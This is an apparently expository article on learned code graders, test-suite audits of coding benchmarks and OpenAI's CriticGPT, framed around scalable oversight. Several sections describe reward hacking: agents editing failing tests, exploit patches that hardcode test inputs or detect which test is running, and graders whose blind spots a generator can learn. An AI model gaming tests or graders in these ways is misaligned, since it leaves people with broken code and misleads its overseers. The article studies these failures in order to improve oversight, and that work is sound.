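# Learned graders for AI-written code: accuracy under distribution shift and use in oversight

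## What it means to grade a program, and how a grader is itself checked

A learned grader is a machine-learning model that judges computer programs. It may output a score, a *verdict* on whether the program is correct, or written comments like those in a code review. Papers also call such a model a verifier, judge, critic, reviewer or reward model, mostly depending on how it is used. The model that wrote the program is the *generator*, which is sometimes the same model as the grader.

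Interest in learned graders has grown because AI systems now write more code than people can review. On 22 April 2026, Google's chief executive said in *Cloud Next '26* (Pichai, 2026) that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approve it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company could attribute more than 80% of the lines merged into production to its model, Claude. Both figures are self-reported, and both companies sell coding models.

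Estimates of the share of code written by AI also vary a good deal depending on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier 90% claim about the company. The share looks much lower elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported a *Science* study finding that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub.

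There is better evidence on the strain this puts on reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI coding agents with firms that adopted them late or not at all. Agents raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review before they join the shared codebase) by 23%. The amount of finished software barely changed. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%, and the two economists attribute the gap to code review. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, which relays Ars Technica's account of the study, adds that the time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49% and that the share of changes reviewers sent back nearly doubled. By March 2026, 80% of the firms had some AI tool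 for code review, yet agents left only 23.3% of the review comments.

People still do most of the reviewing, though perhaps not very thoroughly. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of the respondents, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but 58% said they understand the code's intent and not every detail, and 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, and its picture of overwhelmed humans serves the sponsor's interests, but it agrees with the firm-level data on the main point.

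### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers were thinking about this problem, which they call *scalable oversight*, well before coding agents existed. The term dates to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) summarizes that paper's version of the problem as using a limited amount of human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the high cost of frequent human evaluation as one reason the problem arises. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) provides today's standard definition, which is supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) narrows this to weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

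These definitions mix two separate difficulties. There may be too much code to read, or the code may be too hard to judge even with plenty of time. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's own code reviewer, Trębacz offers a working definition that leans toward volume: people's ability to verify code should grow as quickly as AI's capability to produce it. A learned grader could help with either difficulty, even if it is imperfect. When Bowman and colleagues gave people an unreliable chat assistant for hard questions, the people and the assistant together did much better than either alone.

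Whether anyone yet practices scalable oversight depends on the definition. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using the field's research protocols in production, and reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. By contrast, Trębacz's example of scalable oversight in practice is a reviewer that reads every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories.

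### Running a program and reading it

One can find out whether a program works by running it or by reading it.

Grading a program by running it usually means using a *test suite*, a set of unit tests that each run the program on an input and check the result. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, one test might supply 1, 2, 3 and expect 3, and another might supply 4, 9 and expect 9. Passing both tests shows that the program handles those two lists correctly. A program that crashes on them fails, however well commented its code is.

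This approach needs tests and an environment with the libraries, files and services the program requires. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) notes that self-contained programs with accompanying tests are scarce even for programming contests, and that writing tests by hand at scale is impractical. Models can write tests, but these often cover too few cases, and for an open-ended task it is hard to specify what a test should check. Environments are hard to build automatically for compiled languages that lack mature package managers.

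A test suite also misses whatever its inputs don't touch. A program that returns the *last* number in the list passes both tests above. Anyone who reads the program sees the mistake at once. (Suites can also be plainly wrong, and reject good programs.)

Reading a program takes much less setup than running it, because a learned grader can work from the task description and the code alone. It can also judge a half-finished program or a single step in a long job, whereas a test suite may give only one result at the end. The computation required depends on how much the model reasons before answering. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) ask for a one-word answer, Yes or No, which takes a single pass through the model. A grader that reasons at length first may generate thousands of words per program.

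Reading a program can miss behavior that appears only when it runs, such as a library that doesn't work as documented. Campos and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models acting as judges favored their own output, were inconsistent and reacted to edits as superficial as renamed variables. They therefore see a model's reading, which takes fewer resources than testing, as a way to choose which programs to test, while still relying on tests to check them.

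The two methods are not fully independent, because researchers mostly use tests both to train graders and to score them. Campos and colleagues, following common practice, count a program as correct if it passes all its tests. Measured against that label, a grader can make two kinds of error. A *false accept* is a wrong program that the grader passes as correct, and a *false reject* is a correct program that it marks as wrong. But the label's accuracy depends on the test suite. If a grader rejects our last-number program and the suite contains only the two tests above, researchers would count a false reject even though the grader was right.

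### What the grader gets to see

Two graders built on the same model can behave quite differently because their makers hand them different material.

The simplest input to a grader is the *source text*, the program as written, usually along with the task. The text includes names and comments, which help when they are accurate and mislead when they aren't, as when a function called "sort" doesn't sort. A *syntax tree* is the structure that a parser extracts from the text, with each loop, call and assignment nested inside the construct that contains it. The tree omits layout and usually comments, so a grader that works on trees can't learn from what is omitted or be misled by it.

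In everyday code review the usual input is a *diff*, the lines that a change adds and removes. A diff is conveniently short, but it leaves out the rest of the program. Whether deleting a check for missing data is a bug, for example, depends on whether the program makes the same check elsewhere, which the diff doesn't show. Giving the grader the *whole repository* addresses this. Trębacz reports that access to the full repository, together with tools, was very important to the performance of OpenAI's reviewer. Even then, the reviewer often lacks the full running environment and information about what the developer intended, so it has to make some calculated guesses.

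When the generator is an agent that works for minutes or hours, the grader can receive its *full working record*: the files it opened, the commands it ran, the output it got back and often its written reasoning. This record can show things that aren't visible in the final program, such as the agent editing a failing test until it passed. But the record is long, so reading it takes a lot of compute, and the generator wrote much of it, including any confident claims that everything now works.

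The last kind of input is a model's *internal activations*, or hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a program. Researchers can train a small classifier, known as a *probe*, to predict from those numbers whether the program is correct. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but they require access to the model's internals. Campos and colleagues also use the activations to predict whether the model's own verdict is correct, which it can be even when the program is not, as when a model rejects a broken program.

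### Four changes that can hurt a grader

A grader that did well on the programs its developers tested it on may do worse on the programs it grades later. Researchers call the difference between the two sets of programs a *distribution shift*. Three such shifts recur in work on code, and training pressure on the generator causes a fourth change of a rather different kind.

*Representation shift* is a change in how a program is written while the task stays the same, such as renaming the variables, stripping the comments, reformatting the lines or solving the problem in C++ instead of Python. Campos and colleagues test the effect of changing the language, using the same problems in Python, C++ and Java. They make sure that no training problem reappears in the evaluation in another language. Otherwise, a grader could do well by memorizing the problem.

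The kind of task can change too. Campos and colleagues train on one benchmark and evaluate on another, using LiveCodeBench, which consists of algorithmic contest problems, and BigCodeBench, which consists of practical tasks that call software libraries. A grader that is good at spotting a flawed search algorithm may not be good at spotting the misuse of a library.

*Generator shift* is a change in who wrote the program, for example a stronger model in place of a weaker one, or an AI system in place of a person. Its effects are hard to separate because a stronger author solves more problems, may make subtler mistakes in the rest, and may also write in a different style. Venkatkrishna and colleagues use separate test sets to study these changes individually. In one, stronger models write the programs, but the wrong programs still fail at least half their tests, as in training. In another, the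 models are still weak, but the wrong programs pass between 70% and 90% of their tests, which makes them much harder to tell from correct ones. A third set contains programs edited to make wrong ones look better and correct ones look worse.

Developers often train a generator by rewarding it for programs that score well. If a learned grader gives the score, the generator can learn what that grader overlooks. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score from a test suite or a grader without doing the intended task. Trębacz describes a version of this as a risk for OpenAI's reviewer, because models might come to write code in ways that avoid being caught.

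Renaming variables doesn't target a grader's weaknesses, so a grader with a few blind spots may still grade many thousands of renamed programs correctly. Training pressure, however, pushes the generator toward those blind spots. A good result on a fixed set of programs gathered before training is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the grader will be during training.

### Four measures

A grader's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, is misleading when most of the programs it grades are correct or most are wrong. If 95% are correct, a grader that accepts every program is right 95% of the time but catches none of the incorrect ones.

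*Balanced accuracy* fixes this by averaging the acceptance rate on correct programs and the rejection rate on wrong ones. A grader that accepts 90% of correct programs and rejects 70% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 80%. The grader that accepts everything has rates of 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

Many graders give a score instead of a verdict, so the number of false accepts depends on the score threshold for accepting a program. *AUROC* (AUC in some papers) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random correct program scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two correct programs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct program scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

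A grader can have a high AUROC on programs pooled from several problems even if it can't distinguish between programs written for the same problem. Suppose nine of ten programs for an easy problem are correct, but only one of ten for a hard problem is. A grader that gives every program for the easy problem 0.8 and every program for the hard one 0.2 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty programs, counting ties as half. Campos and colleagues warn that readers should look at a pooled AUROC alongside the grader's ability to rank the candidates for a single problem.

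*Calibration error* (ECE in papers) is the average gap between a grader's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a grader gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right, the gap for those verdicts is 20 percentage points. A grader can rank programs perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Poor calibration matters to anyone who sends only the doubtful cases to a human, and to developers who use the score as a training reward, as with the grader SWE-RM.

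*Best-of-n selection* both uses a grader and tests it. It samples n programs for the same problem and keeps the one the grader scores highest. If three of eight programs are correct, picking at random succeeds 37.5% of the time, and a useful grader should beat that. Only the ranking within one problem matters here, so the lazy grader above does no better than chance. The generator also limits the success rate, because even a perfect grader needs at least one correct program to choose. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being correct, eight attempts contain at least one correct program about 83% of the time. At 2% per attempt, this falls to about 15%.

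People who build reviewers tend to measure *precision*, the share of flagged problems that are real, and *recall*, the share of real problems that the reviewer flags. Either measure is of little use without the other. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This figure measures recall, but not how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged.

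### Why the same grader is less use on harder tasks

Someone about to merge a program that the grader accepted wants to know how likely it is to be correct. None of these measures gives that probability directly. It depends on both the grader and the *base rate*, the share of all graded programs that are correct.

A hypothetical grader accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If 20% of 1,000 programs are correct, it accepts 180 of the 200 correct programs and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 180 of the 260 accepted programs, or 69%, are correct. On a harder task, where only 2% of 1,000 programs are correct, it accepts 18 of the 20 correct programs and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 18 of the 116 accepted programs, or 16%, are correct.

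| Share of programs that are correct | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 855 | 5 | 99% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The grader's balanced accuracy is 90% in every row. If *p* is the share of programs that are correct, *a* the acceptance rate on correct programs and *f* the acceptance rate on wrong ones, the share of accepted programs that are correct is *ap* / (*ap* + *f*(1 − *p*)). To raise this share back to 69% on the harder task without accepting more of the correct programs, the grader would have to accept only about 0.8% of wrong programs instead of 10%.

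The calculation is favorable to the grader because it assumes that the 90% and 10% rates stay the same as tasks get harder. They may well change, since hard problems can produce wrong programs that are nearly right, and a grader may accept more of those.

In the top row, the main problem is false rejections. With 950 correct programs and 50 wrong ones, the grader rejects 95 correct programs and 45 wrong ones, so about two of every three rejections are mistaken. Trębacz observes that developers have specific expectations about a reviewer's signal-to-noise ratio. If two of every three objections are wrong, developers may soon stop reading them.

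## Audits of the test suites that supply the right answers

Researchers mostly use test results both to train graders and to score them, so errors in a test suite can affect both a grader's training and its measured accuracy. For example, Venkatkrishna and colleagues train graders to predict the outcome of a program without running it, and *Dockerless* (2026) describes a grader for patches (proposed changes to an existing codebase) that learns from unit test results.

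A suite can be wrong in both directions at once. Suppose the task is to write a function `median` that returns the middle value of an odd number of numbers, and raises a `ValueError` if the list is empty. The suite makes three checks:

```python
assert median([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert median([4, 7, 9]) == 7
with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="empty list"):
    median([])
```

Two programs attempt the task:

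```python
def median(xs):                          # program A
    if not xs:
        raise ValueError("empty list")
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]

def median(xs):                          # program B
    if not xs:
        raise ValueError("no numbers given")
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

Program A never sorts the list, so for 9, 1, 5 it returns 1 instead of 5. It still passes, a false accept, because both lists in the suite are already in order. Program B is correct but fails, a false reject, because the last check requires particular wording in the error message that the task description doesn't mention.

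Most collections of realistic coding tasks come from GitHub. Each task consists of an issue (a bug report or feature request), the repository as it stood at the time, and the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix, which is called the *reference patch* or gold patch. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that collections admit a task after checking only that the reference patch passes the tests and the original code fails them. This check shows that a solution can pass, but not that other correct solutions will pass or that wrong ones will fail.

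### More tests, lower scores

In 2023 one of the most widely used coding benchmarks was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that raised the average to 764. For each problem, ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs, and the tool produced around 1,000 more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or dropping an item from a list. A program counted as wrong if its output differed from the reference solution's on any input.

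Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models. GPT-4 went from 88.4% of problems solved to 76.2%, and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it. The original tests missed an error in one of ChatGPT's programs, which was supposed to return the sorted common elements of two lists. The program sorted them and then turned the result into a set, which doesn't preserve order.

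The choice of tests mattered more than their number. A suite of about 14 tests per problem, chosen because they caught other models' wrong programs, lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%, whereas tests chosen to exercise every branch of the code lowered it only to 86.0%. Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, one of which was a date checker that rejected 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets.

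### Correct fixes that fail

SWE-bench, released in 2023, used real issues from 12 open-source Python projects instead of short exercises. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and in 2024 published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the slowdown was due to the models or the tests.

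OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results. The audit covered 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that the model o3 didn't consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they enforced details of one particular implementation. The tests for one problem in the pylint project import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so many valid solutions crash on import.
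- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for things the description didn't ask for. A sympy problem describes one bug, but its tests cover three.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other flaws.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems that models often failed. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. Looking only at problems that models fail also makes an audit more likely to find correct programs that the tests reject than wrong programs that they accept, since a wrong program that passes looks like a success.

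Some models passed these tests for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI, and in July 2026 it audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task inside its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found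 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The flaws were overly strict tests, descriptions that omit something the tests enforce, misleading descriptions, and tests with such low coverage that incomplete fixes pass. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which the engineers chose as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark and the model-assisted review for only 4.1%. So the model-assisted review was weakest on the flaw that causes false accepts, which matter most for oversight. Neither review covered tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

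OpenAI has some interest in blaming the tests because its models compete on these benchmarks, but the benchmark's maintainers also found many problems. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When they rewrote a flagged instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the reference patch had to solve the new version from the text alone.

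For 223 of these 480 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to stop a script from running the whole repository's tests, so 66% isn't the rate of wrong labels. Some labels had clearly been wrong, though. In one task, the tests expected an application's name without its ".app" ending, but the instruction didn't say to leave it off. After Dan and colleagues added this to the instruction, all five systems they compared solved the task, which no earlier setup had done.

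Training sets get less scrutiny than benchmarks, and their labels look worse. Zhang and colleagues audited one, SWE-Gym, using Claude and GPT models to check each test assertion against the issue. If either family flagged an assertion as possibly rejecting a correct patch, agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected such a fix. Two of the researchers checked 45 flagged assertions without seeing the models' verdicts, and they agreed that what 33 of them required could not be determined from the issue or the repository. The 55% is therefore probably approximate.

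Flawed tests were most common in the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Choosing hard tasks by their low pass rate therefore also brings in many with flawed tests.

### Wrong fixes that pass

False accepts are harder to find because people have little reason to investigate a success. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) searches for them by attacking the test suites. Rajan published the audit in June 2026 and had expanded it considerably by November.

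The attacker is a language model. It receives the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which is labeled as the fix it must not submit. It then proposes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the issue. Patches to which the model assigns fairly high confidence are run in the task's Docker image, a packaged copy of the software environment.

Passing shows only that a patch satisfies the tests, so Rajan compares each passing patch with the reference. Rajan first excludes patches that differ from the reference only in spacing or comments. For the rest, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan runs the script on both the patch and the reference. A patch counts as an exploit if its result differs from the reference's on at least one input.

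Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 22.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model, averaged 57.8% over three runs with the same prompt and test suites, so the exploit rate depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. Some exploits were blatant. One returned the literal text "memoryview" for any input of that type, and another behaved correctly only when it detected that one of two particular tests was running. Others differed from the reference only on inputs that the issue doesn't mention, where more than one behavior may be acceptable. Counting only differences on inputs stated in the issue lowers Sonnet 5.5's rate to 21.8%.

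Rajan then attacked several benchmarks released in 2026. Sonnet 5.5 generally got two attempts per task, one with only the information an ordinary agent would have and one after also seeing the tests. An attack counted only if the patch failed an additional test or a corrected grading script that the reference passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 (sampled from 642) | 23 (23%) |
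| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

The first row is striking because it comes after the 404-hour repair, though Dan and colleagues mostly corrected instructions and grading scripts. When their engineers noticed a task with a weak test suite, they discarded the task instead of writing new tests. This approach helps much less with false accepts than with false rejects. One exploit that survived was a lookup table for the 16 queries in the tests, submitted for a task that called for code to rewrite database-style queries. On another 35 of the 100 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan's checks were inconclusive about whether it was correct, so the 23 is a lower bound for this attacker. On the two Terminal-Bench sets of command-line and scientific tasks, attacks worked only when the model had seen the grading code.

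A task whose tests would accept a wrong patch may seldom receive one. Of 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted on DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The share was higher in SWE-smith's training data, where the developers kept only attempts that passed the tests and used them to fine-tune an open coding agent. Of 873 such patches, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case the issue describes, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. Seven of the nine wrong fixes in another training set, Open-SWE-Traces, were simply incomplete or broke something else, although agents do sometimes cheat tests deliberately.

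Estimates of false accepts vary widely. In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found that 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong, even on tasks that had survived their audit, and they couldn't determine whether another 37.3% were correct. Rajan notes that another 2026 audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, compared with 0.9% in Rajan's own audit. These studies differ in who wrote the patches and in the standard of proof. Zhang and colleagues count a patch as wrong if it breaks any existing behavior that the reference preserves. For the DeepSWE figure, Rajan requires a difference on a stated requirement and three model verdicts that the patch is wrong.

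### How a model-run audit can miscount

The first version of Rajan's audit reported that 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) were hackable. In three of those 14, the only patch that passed was the reference fix, which the attacker had produced while looking for a wrong patch. The original procedure did not catch this. The corrected figure is 11 tasks (22.4%).

Attackers submit correct fixes as exploits more often when they can't see the reference patch. When Rajan removed it from Sonnet 5.5's prompt, 28 of 91 passing "exploits" (31%) matched the reference, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the model could see part of it. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct fix, and the model may also have memorized some fixes. If the judge can't see the reference patch either, the audit can count correct programs as proof that the tests are broken.

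Models also did badly at repairing the suites. Of 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference patch, so adding them would have created new false rejects. Rajan had a model judge read the generated tests and decide whether each would block its target exploit. Running the tests gave a clear result for 61 of the judge's positive verdicts, and only 31 of those were right. In one run, the judge reported that seven of eight tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

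Reading without running code may work better for other parts of an audit. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's ratings, made without running code, matched the final verdict on whether a task rejects correct fixes for 91% of tasks, and GPT's matched for 95%. These figures are probably too high, because the same two model families helped produce the final verdicts.

Rajan's 49 tasks come from only two of SWE-bench's 12 repositories. In Rajan's training-data, leaderboard and newer benchmark audits, Claude models made every judgment that a patch was wrong, and no person labeled any of the cases.

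### What a grader inherits from its labels

The training procedure in *Dockerless* shows how label errors get into a grader. A teacher model explores the repository, reasons about a patch and reaches a verdict. The developers keep its reasoning as training material only if the verdict agrees with the unit tests. When the tests are right, this filters out bad reasoning. But with the `median` suite above, it would discard reasoning that identified program A's missing sort and keep reasoning that overlooked it.

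Training on labels from overly strict tests can teach a grader to reward resemblance to the original project. One SWE-Gym task asks for a deprecation warning without specifying the wording, but its hidden test requires the exact sentence that the project's developers wrote. A grader that sees only the issue and the patch can't predict the resulting labels by working out whether the patch is correct, but it could predict them by recognizing the developers' sentence.

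Label errors would do less harm if they were random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a simple model of training a generator on test results. In this model, errors multiply the training signal by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept and ρ⁻ is the share of correct programs that they reject. With rates of 10% and 20%, 70% of the signal remains, and it still favors correct programs. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested random errors by flipping test results during training, but its controlled experiments did not include persistent blind spots.

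Real test suites have blind spots that let some wrong programs pass. Such a program passes every time it is submitted, so more data won't average the error out. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect by training small models on the same Python problems with either the original tests, about three per problem, or a larger set of about 105 per problem. On new problems, the models trained with the larger suites did only 0.20 percentage points better. The training run was short and the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. In the SWE-Gym experiments, fixing false rejects helped, and models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the false accepts made no detectable difference.

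Both experiments trained generators with GRPO, and flawed test suites would probably harm a grader more. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and provides no training signal if all of them receive the same reward, so a suite that rejects every reasonable patch does little damage. In SWE-Gym, flawed tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of the groups of attempts but only 0.9% of the groups that the model could learn from. A grader trained directly on labeled patches lacks this protection. Unless its developers filter out such tasks, it is trained to treat every correct patch for them as wrong.

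Label errors also distort a grader's measured accuracy. Suppose researchers test a grader on 1,000 patches that passed their tests and 1,000 that failed. As in SWE-Gym, 26% of the passing patches are wrong, and we'll assume that 10% of the failing ones are correct. A perfect grader would accept 740 of the passing patches and reject 900 of the failing ones, for a measured balanced accuracy of 82%, while one that always agreed with the suite, mistakes included, would score 100%. A grader with a true balanced accuracy of 90%, equally good at accepting correct patches and rejecting wrong ones, would score about 76% if its mistakes were unrelated to the suite's.

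A grader in this example can therefore score above 82% only by agreeing with some wrong labels. The grader's mistakes may well be related to the suite's, because a bug subtle enough to escape the tests can also escape a reader. In that case, the measured score may overstate the grader's accuracy.

### The case for tests

Tests remain the default for good reasons. Once the environment is set up, they take little compute to run, and apart from the occasional flaky test, they give the same program the same result every time. Their results also don't depend on the code's style. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that methods that don't run the code sometimes respond to stylistic patterns instead of whether the code works, though it also notes that tests can be brittle.

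Mistakes in a suite are also easier to correct than mistakes in a trained model. Someone can find the faulty assertion, change it or the task description, and rerun all the old patches. Zhang and colleagues added one sentence to the description of a task their model had failed in all eight attempts, and the model then solved it in seven of eight. For each of the 23 hackable tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, Rajan produced a test that the reference patch passes and the exploit fails.

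## CriticGPT: a trained critic working with human reviewers

Many coding tasks have no test suite, so developers also train models on human judgments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook a bug, the model can earn a high score for code that doesn't work.

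In 2024 OpenAI tried giving these raters a learned grader called CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to write critiques of code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The approach of using a trained critic to help a person judge model-written code began with this study. Saunders and colleagues had trained models to write critiques in 2022, but used smaller models, a less demanding evaluation and no RLHF. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (November 2026) still credited the OpenAI study with showing that a critic that reports more problems is also wrong more often.

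CriticGPT receives a request and the program written in response, and returns comments attached to quoted lines of the program. One request asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. GPT-4's solution checked whether the file's full path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir_old`, would also pass this check. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the code's other problems.

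### Training on inserted bugs

Most of the training data came from bugs that people had put into programs on purpose. The training had five steps:

1. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written so that it contained a subtle bug. They then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
2. Critic models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The same contractor compared three of these critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it contained trivial or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
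4. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings.
5. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, OpenAI gave the contractors a critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find.

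An inserted bug gives the contractor something definite to check. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of an ordinary low-rated answer was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. In an evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of human raters, a critic trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

The reward model is also a learned grader, but it grades critiques instead of programs and is trained on people's preferences. It may therefore score a critique highly just because it sounds right.

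### Finding more bugs and inventing more

A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but it is also more likely to include a nitpick or a hallucinated bug (the paper's term for a problem the program doesn't have).

OpenAI managed this trade-off with a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. Maja Trębacz, who later gave the talk on OpenAI's deployed code reviewer, devised it. The procedure forces the critic to start quoting a passage from the program, so that it has to find something to comment on. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another quotation in each. Four rounds produce 28 critiques, 4 in the first round and 8 in each of the others. The procedure then picks the critique with the highest value of

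reward model score + *λ* × number of quoted passages

where *λ* sets the bonus for length. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward model score of 1.0, and one with five comments has a score of 0.4. If *λ* is 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If *λ* is 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The four settings that OpenAI tried gave averages of two to five comments, and most of the reported results use the setting that gives four.

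Developers can change *λ* without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which value was best for collecting training data, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole RLHF process for each setting.

### Human, critic and both together

OpenAI tested the critic on two sets of programs, one with additional inserted bugs and one with natural bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes. The natural bugs came from programs that a contractor had rated poorly and identified a clear problem in. They were less severe and easier for people to find, which isn't surprising, since a person had already found each of them.

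Contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers also wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. In the team condition, they started from CriticGPT's critique. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Contractors then compared critiques without knowing their source, and nobody rated their own.

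In code with inserted bugs, the critic caught many more bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. For natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

| Results on natural bugs | Coverage of serious problems | Nitpicks and invented bugs | Preferred to an unaided person's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
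| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

The human reviewer contributed to the team mainly by removing false claims. A critic can also make fewer false claims by reporting less, so OpenAI compared the team with CriticGPT at several length settings. CriticGPT alone did not match both the team's coverage and its rate of false claims at any setting. This is the study's best evidence for keeping a person involved, because raters did not prefer the team's critiques to CriticGPT's.

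The paper reports 69% intervals instead of the usual 95%. A 95% interval around the 62.8% would run from roughly 58% to 67%, which still excludes an even split.

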